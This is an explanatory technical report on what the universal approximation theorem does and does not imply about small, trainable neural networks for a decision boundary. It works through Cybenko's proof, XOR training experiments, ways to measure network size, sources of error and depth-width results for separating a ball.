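# Does the universal approximation theorem guarantee a small, learnable neural network for a given decision boundary?

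## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple parts, with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. People often use one as a classifier, which takes a list of measurements, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs one of a few classes, such as "cat" or "dog". The universal approximation theorem is the best-known mathematical result on what such functions can represent. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989. Loosely put, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance, however small, some network with a single layer of internal units stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the region.

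It is tempting to go further. Suppose an engineer has a classification problem in which the true dividing line between the classes is unknown but reasonable. Networks can represent any such line, the reasoning goes, so a modest network for this one must exist, and training will find it. That inference runs four claims together:

1. Existence: some network comes close to the dividing line.
2. Size: that network is small enough to store and run.
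3. Training: the training procedure finds its weights.
4. New cases: the trained network is right on inputs that were not among its examples.

Of the four claims, only the claim of existence follows from the theorem. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes much the same distinctions and remarks that without a theory of training "the existence of a good predictor may be computationally irrelevant".

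Recent texts differ on what the theorem implies. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) concludes directly from the theorem that one can easily train networks to predict complicated time series. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, warns physics students of two "blind spots", namely how many units a given accuracy requires and how to find the parameters. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that their opponents cite the theorem to argue that a large enough network can represent intelligence. They reply that the theorem is only an existence result, which is sound regardless of one's view of their wider thesis.

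### Units, layers and boundaries

A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. In symbols, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes $\sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. Older work mostly used sigmoidal activation functions, S-shaped curves that tend to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right, such as $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The usual modern choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which is zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. The activation function can't be a straight line, because any stack of units would then compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

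Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, and each later layer takes the results of the one before it, ending with an output unit. The layers before the output unit are called hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between units, and the activation functions they use. A designer fixes the architecture before training, which changes only the weights and biases.

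Each possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. A classifier divides that space into decision regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. A single unit with an increasing activation function has a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers on the examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Then it repeats. One step is

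$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The procedure uses only the slope underfoot. If it reaches a hollow from which every small step leads up, a local minimum, it stays there even when much better weights exist elsewhere.

### Exclusive or, by hand and by training

Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest problem that shows all of this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a class.

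No single unit of the ordinary kind can do it. Suppose a unit answers 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The four corners then require

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the two strict inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, which contradicts the last requirement.

Two hidden units are enough. Let

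$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad s = h_1 - 2h_2 - \tfrac12,$$

and let the output unit answer 1 when the score $s$ is positive.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −½ | 0 |

The region where this network outputs 1 is the diagonal strip between the lines $x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac12$ and $x_1 + x_2 = \tfrac32$. The network has nine adjustable numbers, six weights and three biases. So we don't need a theorem to know that a network of this size can compute XOR.

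Training can be slow or fail even when a network is large enough to solve the problem. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, successfully trained the nine-number network with sigmoidal units, but at a learning rate of 0.1 the loss stayed near its starting level for about 70,000 steps before it dropped. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, started gradient descent many times from random weights and counted how often it solved XOR. It did so in 90% of runs with two sigmoidal hidden units and in 23% with two ReLU units. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight, raised the ReLU figure only to 28%. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, ran Adam on 1,000 two-unit ReLU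 networks for ten million steps each, and 296 converged to a loss below $10^{-12}$. That threshold is strict, but the success rate is close to the earlier 28%.

Much of the difficulty in training comes from the ReLU being flat for negative inputs. A unit whose weighted sum is negative at a training point outputs zero there, and still does after a small change to its weights. If the random start leaves every useful unit switched off at one corner of the square, that corner contributes nothing to the gradient that could switch them on. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) uses a similar argument to prove that, in a network with two ReLU units counting towards each answer, gradient descent ends in a local minimum with probability at least 0.75.

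More units make a bad start less likely. In experiments by Świrszcz and colleagues, the success rate of gradient descent on XOR with ReLU units rose from 23% with two hidden units to 47% with three, 70% with four and 89% with six. A network with more units than it needs to represent the target is overparameterized, and here the overparameterized networks were much easier to train than the two-unit network, the smallest that works. The existence of a small network that represents the target therefore doesn't show that training will reliably find a solution at that size.

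XOR proper has only four inputs, so there are no new cases to get wrong. Let the inputs take any value between 0 and 1, though, and the claim about new cases comes apart from the rest. Compare the network above, which depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$, with one that depends only on the difference:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - \tfrac12.$$

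Both networks have the same architecture and are right on all four corners, but at the centre of the square the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Theiss and colleagues found both kinds among their trained networks, with 156 of the 296 in the sum family and 140 in the difference family. Both kinds fit the four examples equally well, and the random initialisation determined which one training produced.

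### What counts as small

The most common measure of size is the number of hidden units. Hutter shows in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that one hidden layer of $T/n$ threshold units, rounded up, can separate any two-class labelling of $T$ points in $n$ dimensions, provided the points are in general position (no accidental alignments). A threshold unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a set level and 0 otherwise. XOR has four points in two dimensions, so 4/2 = 2 units are enough. For MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 360 units are enough to cover all ten digits.

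Each of those 360 units reads all 784 pixels of an image, so the hidden layer has over 280,000 weights. The number of weights is a better guide than the number of units to how much storage and computation the network needs. The result holds for *any* labelling, including one that assigns the digits at random, so the fact that 360 units are enough is no evidence that the network has learned anything about handwriting.

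Unit counts can be even more misleading than this. Hutter points out that a single unit can compute XOR if its activation function is $\sin^2$, which rises and falls again; $\sin^2\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(x_1+x_2)\big)$ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0 at the four corners. A single unit can even fit any finite data set as closely as desired if it uses a certain fixed, pathological activation function. The unit count leaves out the complexity in the activation function and in the digits of the weights.

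One may also ask how large the weights are. A sigmoidal unit approximates a sharp step only when its weights are large, and a network with few units may need enormous weights to represent fine detail. Training pushes weights toward larger values even for XOR. Yang and colleagues saw the weights keep drifting long after all four answers were right, because a sigmoidal output never quite reaches 0 or 1 at finite weights.

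The strictest measure of a network's size is the total number of bits needed to write it down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for this measure by pointing out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight, which neither counting weights nor limiting their magnitude would detect. The paper proposes choosing the network that minimizes the bits for the network plus the bits for the data given the network. This total still depends on the code chosen for the weights, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) starts from that problem.

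Theorists usually call a network small if its size, however measured, grows no faster than a fixed power of the input dimension $d$ and of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. General guarantees allow much faster growth. For target functions with $k$ derivatives, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient size for one hidden layer that grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/k}$. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, halving the error multiplies this size by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. This is an upper bound for the whole class of functions, so a particular boundary may need far fewer units.

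### What counts as learnable

Hutter writes that representation is "necessary but not sufficient for learnability". The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the classical definition of learnability. As Bottou and Bousquet summarize it in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, a problem is learnable when a "probably approximately correct" algorithm of polynomial complexity exists for it. Such an algorithm returns, with high probability, a rule with low error, and its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. For neural networks, the more useful question is whether the training method people actually have can learn the boundary. In this report, a boundary is learnable if a stated method reaches low error on new cases with a feasible number of examples and steps.

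Whether a boundary is learnable therefore depends on the training method, sometimes drastically. Świrszcz and colleagues also tried a "flattened" XOR, with the points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) in one class and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) in the other. With three sigmoidal hidden units, gradient descent solved it in 100% of runs and Adam in none. On ordinary XOR, with the same architecture, gradient descent succeeded in 100% of runs and Adam in 98%. A report that a network "could not learn" a boundary is therefore incomplete if it omits the optimizer.

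Learnability also depends on the distribution of the data, which is how often each kind of input occurs. If new inputs fall close to the corners of the square, the sum network and the difference network are equally good. If many fall near the centre, at least one of them will do badly. Learnability depends on the available computation as well. Running 70,000 training steps takes little computation for a nine-number network, but may be impractical for a network with billions of weights.

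### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet give a decomposition that puts these distinctions into one equation. Write $E(f)$ for the expected error of a classifier $f$ on new cases, and consider four classifiers. The best one possible is $f^*$. The best one that the chosen architecture can represent is $f_F$. The one in that architecture that fits the training examples best is $f_n$, and the one that training actually returns is $\tilde f_n$. The excess error of the returned classifier, averaged over the random draw of training examples, is the average of

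$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimization error from training that does not reach the best weights.

XOR with four equally likely corners can produce approximation, estimation or optimization error alone. A single ordinary unit gets at most three corners right, so its approximation error is 25%, and more data or training cannot lower it. Two ReLU units trained on all four corners have no approximation or estimation error, so every failed run in the experiments above is due to optimization error alone. If the corner (1, 1) is left out of the training set, a two-unit network can fit the other three perfectly and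 still answer 1 at the missing corner, which is an estimation error of 25%.

The universal approximation theorem concerns only approximation error. It guarantees that this error shrinks towards zero as the architecture grows, but gives no figure for a fixed architecture. With the number of examples held fixed, a larger family of classifiers typically has a higher estimation error, and Bottou and Bousquet add that it takes longer to train. Optimization error may well fall, as it did when adding ReLU units eliminated most of the failures in the XOR runs.

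## Cybenko's 1989 theorem: what it proves about decision regions

By the late 1980s, examples suggested that a single hidden layer could produce quite general decision regions, but nobody had a general theory. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied one for networks whose output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden units. With $N$ hidden units, such a network computes

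$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $x$ is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$, $w_j$ lists the input weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias and $a_j$ is its output weight.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers every continuous activation function that is "discriminatory", a technical property that comes up in the proof below. Theorem 2 is the version people usually quote. It covers every continuous sigmoidal function, including ones that wiggle on their way from 0 to 1. Both theorems reach the same conclusion:

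$$\text{for every continuous } f \text{ and every } \varepsilon > 0, \text{ there are } N, a_j, w_j, b_j \text{ such that } |G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \text{ for every } x.$$

The number of units and the weights depend on the target $f$ and the error $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ may require a different network with many more units. Cybenko writes that the result holds "providing that no constraints are placed" on the number of units or the size of the weights. The theorem is strong because its bound holds "for every $x$", which limits the error at the worst point of the cube and not just on average.

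The statement would be false if $N$ came first, meaning that a single number of units had to work for all targets. For example, with one input and threshold units, each unit jumps at one point, so a target that swings between 0 and 1 a hundred times needs at least a hundred units to keep the error below ½. Continuous targets can swing any number of times, so no fixed $N$ is enough for all of them.

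Theorem 3 concerns a classifier $f$ that divides the cube into $k$ decision regions, with $f(x) = j$ when $x$ lies in region $j$. The regions must be measurable, meaning they have a well-defined volume, which is true of any region one could draw. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a network $G$ and a part $D$ of the cube, with volume at least $1 - \varepsilon$, such that $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $D$. If $\varepsilon$ is below ½, rounding $G$ to the nearest whole number gives the right class everywhere in $D$.

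### A proof that builds no network

Cybenko argues by contradiction.

1. Let $S$ be the set of all functions that these networks compute, for all values of $N$. Two networks side by side make another network, so $S$ is closed under addition and scaling. Suppose that some continuous function stays a fixed distance away from everything in $S$. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a linear functional, a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function and respects sums and multiples, which is zero on all of $S$ but not zero everywhere.
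2. By the Riesz representation theorem, this functional is an integral against a signed measure $\mu$, which one can picture as positive and negative charge spread over the cube. So $\int \sigma(w \cdot x + b)\, d\mu = 0$ for every choice of $w$ and $b$. The charge cancels exactly against every possible hidden unit. An activation function is discriminatory if only the zero measure can do this, so for such a function we already have a contradiction, and Theorem 1 follows.
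3. It remains to show that sigmoidal functions are discriminatory. Consider the unit $\sigma(\lambda(w \cdot x + b) + c)$ and let $\lambda$ grow without limit. Its output tends to 1 on one side of the plane $w \cdot x + b = 0$, to 0 on the other side, and equals $\sigma(c)$ on the plane itself. In the limit the cancellation reads $\mu(\text{side}) + \sigma(c)\,\mu(\text{plane}) = 0$ for every $c$. Sending $c$ to minus infinity removes the second term, so the charge on each side of every plane adds up to zero.
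4. Every slab between two parallel planes therefore has total charge zero too. A sine or cosine wave that varies in one direction is almost constant on thin slabs, so its integral against $\mu$ is also zero. A measure that cancels against all such waves is itself zero, which contradicts step 1.

The published proof of the sigmoidal case had a mistake. In a short correction with the same title, *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, Cybenko (1992) thanked Raymond Melton for finding it and for supplying an argument that gets from the half-spaces to the waves. The theorems did not change.

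The proof is by contradiction, and none of its four steps produces a usable network. The error $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the argument, so it doesn't show how $N$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The size of the weights matters only in the third step, where the weights go to infinity.

### Where the errors fall

A classifier's target jumps at the decision boundary, but a network with a continuous activation function has a continuous output. The output will therefore be wrong at some points near the boundary, and Cybenko gives two ways to limit this error.

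Theorem 3 limits the volume of the set where the network errs. Its proof combines Theorem 2 with Lusin's theorem. By Lusin's theorem, any measurable function on the cube agrees with some continuous function except on a set of volume less than $\varepsilon$, and Theorem 2 then applies to that continuous function. As Cybenko points out, the proof does not control where the exceptional set lies.

This gap is serious when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs, the points whose coordinates all lie between 0.05 and 0.95 fill $0.9^{100}$ of the cube, which is less than 0.003% of its volume. A network could misclassify every one of these points and still meet the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. If all the data lay in this region, the network could misclassify all of it.

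Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) closed part of this gap by replacing volume with any finite measure on the inputs, including the probability distribution of the data. Some network then misclassifies new cases with probability less than $\varepsilon$. That network depends on the distribution, which is unknown in practice, as well as on the target and the error.

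Cybenko's other result does control the place of the errors. Let $D$ now be a single closed region, one that includes its own boundary, and let $\Delta(x, D)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $D$. Define

$$f_\varepsilon(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\varepsilon - \Delta(x, D)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This function is 1 on $D$, falls steadily to 0 over a distance $\varepsilon$ outside it, and is 0 beyond that. It is continuous, so by Theorem 2 some network stays within ½ of it everywhere. A classifier that labels a point "inside" when the network's output is at least ½ is right at every point of $D$ and at every point at least $\varepsilon$ away from $D$. Its only possible errors are points just outside $D$ that it labels "inside". For a disc of radius 0.3 in the unit square and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these all lie in the ring between radius 0.30 and radius 0.31, which is about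 1.9% of the square.

If the classes leave a gap between them, there need be no errors on either. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, uses the two distances together. For disjoint closed regions $V$ and $W$ in the cube, the function

$$g(x) = \frac{\Delta(x, W) - \Delta(x, V)}{\Delta(x, W) + \Delta(x, V)}$$

is continuous, equals 1 on $V$ and equals −1 on $W$. Any network that stays within a distance less than 1 of $g$ has the right sign on both.

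Sutherland notes that large enough networks can fit any labelling of a finite set of points, so the full family of networks can't be learned in Valiant's sense, which requires a single number of examples that works for every target and distribution. Methods that start with small networks and allow larger ones as the data justify them can still succeed under a weaker definition.

### Counting units with one input

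In the closing section, Cybenko writes that the paper has "focused only on existence". It leaves open how many units are needed for a given accuracy and which properties of the target determine that number. He guesses that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of approximation problems to become exponentially harder as inputs are added.

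With one input the number is modest, and one can write the network down. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook, starts from the fact that a logistic unit $\sigma(wx + b)$ with a large weight is nearly a step, located at $x = -b/w$. Subtracting one step from another gives a bump,

$$\sigma(w(x - 0.3)) - \sigma(w(x - 0.7)),$$

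which for $w = 1000$ is close to 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and close to 0 elsewhere. Each edge takes less than 0.01 to go from 1% to 99% of its height.

A classifier for this interval doesn't need such steep edges. The bump is symmetric around 0.5 and falls away on both sides, so it has the same value at 0.3 and 0.7 and is higher only between them. With $w = 10$, that value is about 0.482. Two hidden units with a cut-off at exactly that value therefore give the decision region from 0.3 to 0.7 without error. Cybenko's theorems rely on approximating a function that jumps, which is harder than getting the boundary right.

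For a general target, place one bump of the right height on each of $N$ short intervals, using $2N$ units. Sutherland's version saves half of them by building a staircase. Suppose that the slope of the target $g$ is never more than $M$ in size. Put steps at $b_i = i\varepsilon/M$ and let each step add the change in $g$ since the previous one:

$$f(x) = g(0) + \sum_{i \ge 1} \big(g(b_i) - g(b_{i-1})\big)\, \mathbf{1}(x \ge b_i).$$

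The staircase equals $g$ at each step. Between steps, $g$ changes by at most $M \cdot \varepsilon/M = \varepsilon$, so the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The network needs $M/\varepsilon$ threshold units, rounded up. For a maximum slope of 10 and a maximum error of 0.01, that is 1,000 units, or fewer if $g$ has flat stretches, which need no new steps.

This proof gives both the weights and $N$, but only because the height of every step is taken from the target, which must already be known. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes the construction as a lookup table and says it is not a practical prescription.

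### The same construction with many inputs

With $d$ inputs, the intervals become boxes. A network can mark out one box with a pair of steep units for each input, where each pair produces a bump of height $h$ when its input is in range. The bumps add up to $dh$ inside the box and at most $(d-1)h$ outside it. A unit in a second hidden layer with its threshold halfway between these values, at $(d - \tfrac12)h$, switches on only inside the box. A weighted sum of such units can give each box its own height.

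The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. Covering the unit cube with boxes of side $\delta$ takes about $(1/\delta)^d$ of them. If the target has slope at most $M$, keeping its change across each box within $\varepsilon$ takes about $(M/\varepsilon)^d$ boxes. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10 boxes for one input, 100 for two and ten billion for ten. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it would be $10^{784}$.

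According to Sutherland, exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, so a better construction would not remove it. A counting argument shows why. Divide the cube into $4^d$ boxes of side 0.25, and in each box let the target either rise to a peak of 0.125 or sink to −0.125, with a slope of 1. The choices are independent, so there are $2^{4^d}$ such targets. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no network comes within 0.1 of both. Each target therefore needs its own network, and however the units are arranged, some of these networks take at least $4^d$ bits to specify. With 100 inputs, that is more than $10^{60}$ bits.

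So Cybenko's guess is right for targets limited only in their slope. In almost all of these, though, one box has no relation to the next, and real classification problems probably don't look like that. Sutherland makes this point too, and mentions a result more favourable to small networks. If a program can compute a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in at most $T$ steps, some network of size on the order of $T^2$ can compute it as well. A fairly small network can therefore represent a boundary that a fast program can compute, although the network may have to be deep. Andrew Barron's 1993 theorem covers another favourable class, for which one hidden layer is enough.

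### Which activation functions work

Kurt Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a similar theorem in 1989, the same year as Cybenko, and theirs also requires that "sufficiently many hidden units are available". In a 1991 paper, Hornik showed that the activation function doesn't have to be S-shaped. Any continuous, bounded function works unless it is constant. He concluded that universality comes from the layered architecture rather than the particular activation function, but warned that some activation functions may do better than others on specific learning problems.

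This theorem does not apply directly to the ReLU, because the ReLU is unbounded. But the difference of two ReLUs, $\max(0, t) - \max(0, t-1)$, is continuous and equals 0 for $t \le 0$ and 1 for $t \ge 1$, so it is sigmoidal. Two ReLU units can therefore replace each unit in Theorem 2.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that one hidden layer is universal if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. The result covers activation functions that are piecewise continuous and bounded on every finite interval.

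Polynomial activation functions fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If $\sigma(t) = t^2$, every unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and so does every sum of units. With two inputs, the decision boundary is always a conic section, such as an ellipse, a hyperbola or a pair of lines, so the network can't produce one shaped like a star.

In the other direction, suppose that $\sigma$ is smooth and not a polynomial. The expression

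$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x + b) - \sigma(wx + b)}{h}$$

is a network with two hidden units, and as $h$ shrinks it tends to the derivative of $\sigma(wx+b)$ with respect to $w$. Repeating this $k$ times and setting $w = 0$ gives $x^k$ times the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$. Since $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, that derivative is nonzero for some $b$, so networks can approach every power of $x$. They can therefore approach every polynomial, and by a classical theorem of Weierstrass every continuous function of one variable. Leshno and colleagues extend this to many inputs and to activation functions that aren't smooth.

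The biases are essential. Leshno and colleagues give the example of $\sigma(t) = \sin t$. Without biases, every network with this activation function is odd, meaning $G(-x) = -G(x)$, so none comes close to $\cos x$ on the interval from −1 to 1. They write that their paper "does not concern learning".

### Networks of fixed size

All of these theorems let the number of units, $N$, grow. An engineer works with one architecture, and much less holds for every target when $N$ is fixed.

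Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, prove that the best network of any fixed architecture predicts a number $Y$ from an input $X$ with strictly smaller mean squared error than any constant guess, provided that the average value of $Y$ depends on $X$. The best constant guess is the mean of $Y$, and its error is the variance of $Y$. For sigmoidal units, the theorem also requires the inputs to have a probability density. For ReLU units it does not, but the last hidden layer must have at least two units.

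The proof finds a half-space $A$, all the points on one side of some plane, such that knowing whether $X$ lies in $A$ helps to predict $Y$. Even the smallest architecture can imitate a step at that plane by using large weights. Choosing the best height on each side lowers the squared error by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \mathbf{1}_A)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{1}_A)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 on the half-space and 0 elsewhere. Being able to choose both heights is what matters. Logistic regression, a single logistic unit with no output weight or output bias, lacks that freedom, and Chatterjee and Sudijono construct data from which its best fit is the constant ½.

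The improvement can be tiny. For example, if inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and their class alternates between 0 and 1 over 100 equal stripes, the constant guess has a squared error of 0.25. The best single step separates one stripe at the end from the rest and lowers the error to about 0.2475. As a classifier, this step is right on 51% of inputs instead of 50%. Chatterjee and Sudijono say their theorem shows that networks "always weakly learn", but it concerns the best weights for a known distribution and involves no training.

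The theorem also speaks of a best network as if there were one. What the proof shows is that some weights beat the constant guess, and a best set of weights need not exist. The function $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is a simple example. By the derivative argument above, two logistic units and an output bias can approach it:

$$\frac{\sigma(1 + hx) + \sigma(1 - hx) - 2\sigma(1)}{h^2\, \sigma''(1)} \;\to\; x^2 \quad \text{as } h \to 0.$$

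At $h = 0.1$ the largest error is about 0.001 and the output weights are about 1,100 in size. At $h = 0.01$ the error is about 0.00001 and the weights are about 110,000. As $h$ shrinks, the error gets as close to zero as one likes and the weights grow without limit. The error never reaches zero, because a sum of logistic units is analytic and would have to equal $x^2$ everywhere if it did so on an interval, which is impossible because the sum stays bounded as $x$ grows.

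ReLU networks with one hidden layer avoid this problem for continuous targets on a convex region such as a cube, where mathematicians had proved that a best network exists. It was not known whether the same holds with more layers until *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026) gave a counterexample with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The network has only eleven adjustable numbers, and the target is a continuous function on a square.

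Kassing starts from a function that jumps along a line, with a crease on one side of it. The small network can imitate the jump by a ramp of steepness $t$, and the imitation improves as $t$ grows. Kassing then changes the target in a strip around the line so that it becomes continuous, but in such a way that steeper ramps still fit it better. For the main family of ramps, the squared error exceeds that of the jump by

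$$\frac{25}{8t} + \frac{19M}{12t^2},$$

where $M$ is a positive constant in the design of the target. This excess shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and at infinite steepness the function has a jump, which no ReLU network can compute. Most of the proof goes into showing that no other choice of the eleven numbers does better.

In a network with one hidden layer, two ReLU units can approximate a jump with a ramp centred on the line. A moderately steep ramp of this kind always fits a continuous target better than the jump does. A unit in a second layer can have a bent boundary, which breaks the symmetry.

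For such a target, any sequence of weights whose error approaches the lowest possible value must diverge. Gradient descent may still stop at a local minimum, but there is no global minimum. The best classifier $f_F$ in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition then doesn't exist, so the decomposition has to use the lowest error that the architecture can approach instead. Capping the size of the weights restores a best network, because a continuous loss always attains its minimum over a closed and bounded set of weights. The resulting error is slightly higher, but it falls as the cap rises.

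## Separating a ball from its surroundings: how many units are enough

Sutherland's exponential lower bound comes from targets whose values in one part of the cube are unrelated to their values in the next. A ball, by contrast, has a complete description in its centre and radius. Even so, the size of the network needed to separate it from its surroundings depends on the activation function, whether a cutoff follows the output, and the precision of the stored weights.

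### From a disc to a ball

Start in the plane. Draw $k$ lines around a disc at equal angles, each just touching it, and let one threshold unit per line output 1 on the disc's side. The units add up to $k$ inside the resulting polygon and to at most $k-1$ outside it, so a cutoff at $k - \tfrac12$ makes the polygon the decision region. Its area exceeds the disc's by a fraction

$$\frac{k}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{k} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3k^2},$$

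which is 10.3% for 6 units, 2.3% for 12 and 0.6% for 24. Doubling the number of units cuts the excess to about a quarter.

This gets much worse as inputs are added. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) point out in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* that a flat-sided body close to a sphere generally needs a number of faces that grows exponentially with the dimension. With 100 inputs, 200 threshold units can enclose a ball of radius 1 in a cube of side 2, but the cube has more than $10^{69}$ times the ball's volume, and its corners are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

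A better network uses its hidden units to measure distance. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of functions of one input each,

$$|x|^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{100}^2,$$

and a few ReLU units can approximate each term. Divide the interval from −1 to 1 into 20 pieces of length 0.1 and join the corresponding points of the parabola with straight segments. Twenty ReLU units and a constant produce this function. The segments lie above the parabola by at most $0.1^2/4 = 0.0025$. For all 100 inputs, that makes 2,000 units in one hidden layer, whose weighted sum $S(x)$ exceeds $|x|^2$ by at most 0.25. A cutoff on $S$ then gives the classifier. A grid with only ten cells along each axis would have $10^{100}$ cells.

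To see how much an error of 0.25 matters, take points spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1, and a ball of squared radius 33.3, which holds about half of them and sticks out through the cube's faces. With the cutoff at 33.3, the network misclassifies about 2% of the points. The excess is nearly the same everywhere (average 0.167, standard deviation below 0.01), so raising the cutoff by 0.167 brings the share misclassified below 0.1%.

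For one-variable functions limited only in their slope, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) shows that a ReLU layer with width of order $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, the same order as for Sutherland's staircase. For the parabola, a width of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is enough, because the parabola is smooth and the error therefore falls as the inverse square of the number of pieces.

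### Why the cutoff changes the answer

Some well-known theorems appear to contradict this count. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) construct a target function and a probability distribution for its inputs. The target is built from about $d^2$ thin shells around the origin, each with a plus or minus sign. They prove that a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in $d$. With a second hidden layer, a width of order $d^{19/4}$ is enough.

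The proof uses Fourier transforms, which split a function into waves. A hidden unit varies in only one direction, so all its waves lie along one line through the origin of frequency space. Weighting by the input distribution thickens each line into a tube. The waves of a function that depends only on distance from the origin spread evenly over all directions, but in $d$ dimensions, $n$ tubes cover at most a fraction of about $n e^{-d}$ of a large sphere. The number of units needed to cover a fixed share of the waves therefore grows exponentially with $d$.

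Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, extend this result to a single ball. Each shell is a larger ball minus a smaller one. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of modest width could approximate the indicator of every ball (1 inside, 0 outside) with squared error below $c/d^4$ under every distribution. Then about $d^2$ such networks side by side would approximate the shells, which the earlier result rules out. So for any ball, there is a distribution under which a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to get below that error.

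Both theorems concern networks whose output is a plain weighted sum, and that sum has to approximate the indicator. It must stay near 1 throughout the ball, drop at the surface in every direction, and stay near 0 outside. A classifier's score is much easier to construct because it can take any values as long as it crosses the cutoff at the boundary. The function $|x|^2$ does this and requires a few units per input.

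Two ReLU units in a second hidden layer can turn the score into an indicator by computing a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the score changes. Safran and Shamir's network with two hidden layers works this way, with width of order $d^2/\delta$ for squared error $\delta$ under any continuous distribution. In a classifier, the final cutoff replaces that second layer, so the exponential lower bounds do not apply to the number of units needed for a ball-shaped decision boundary.

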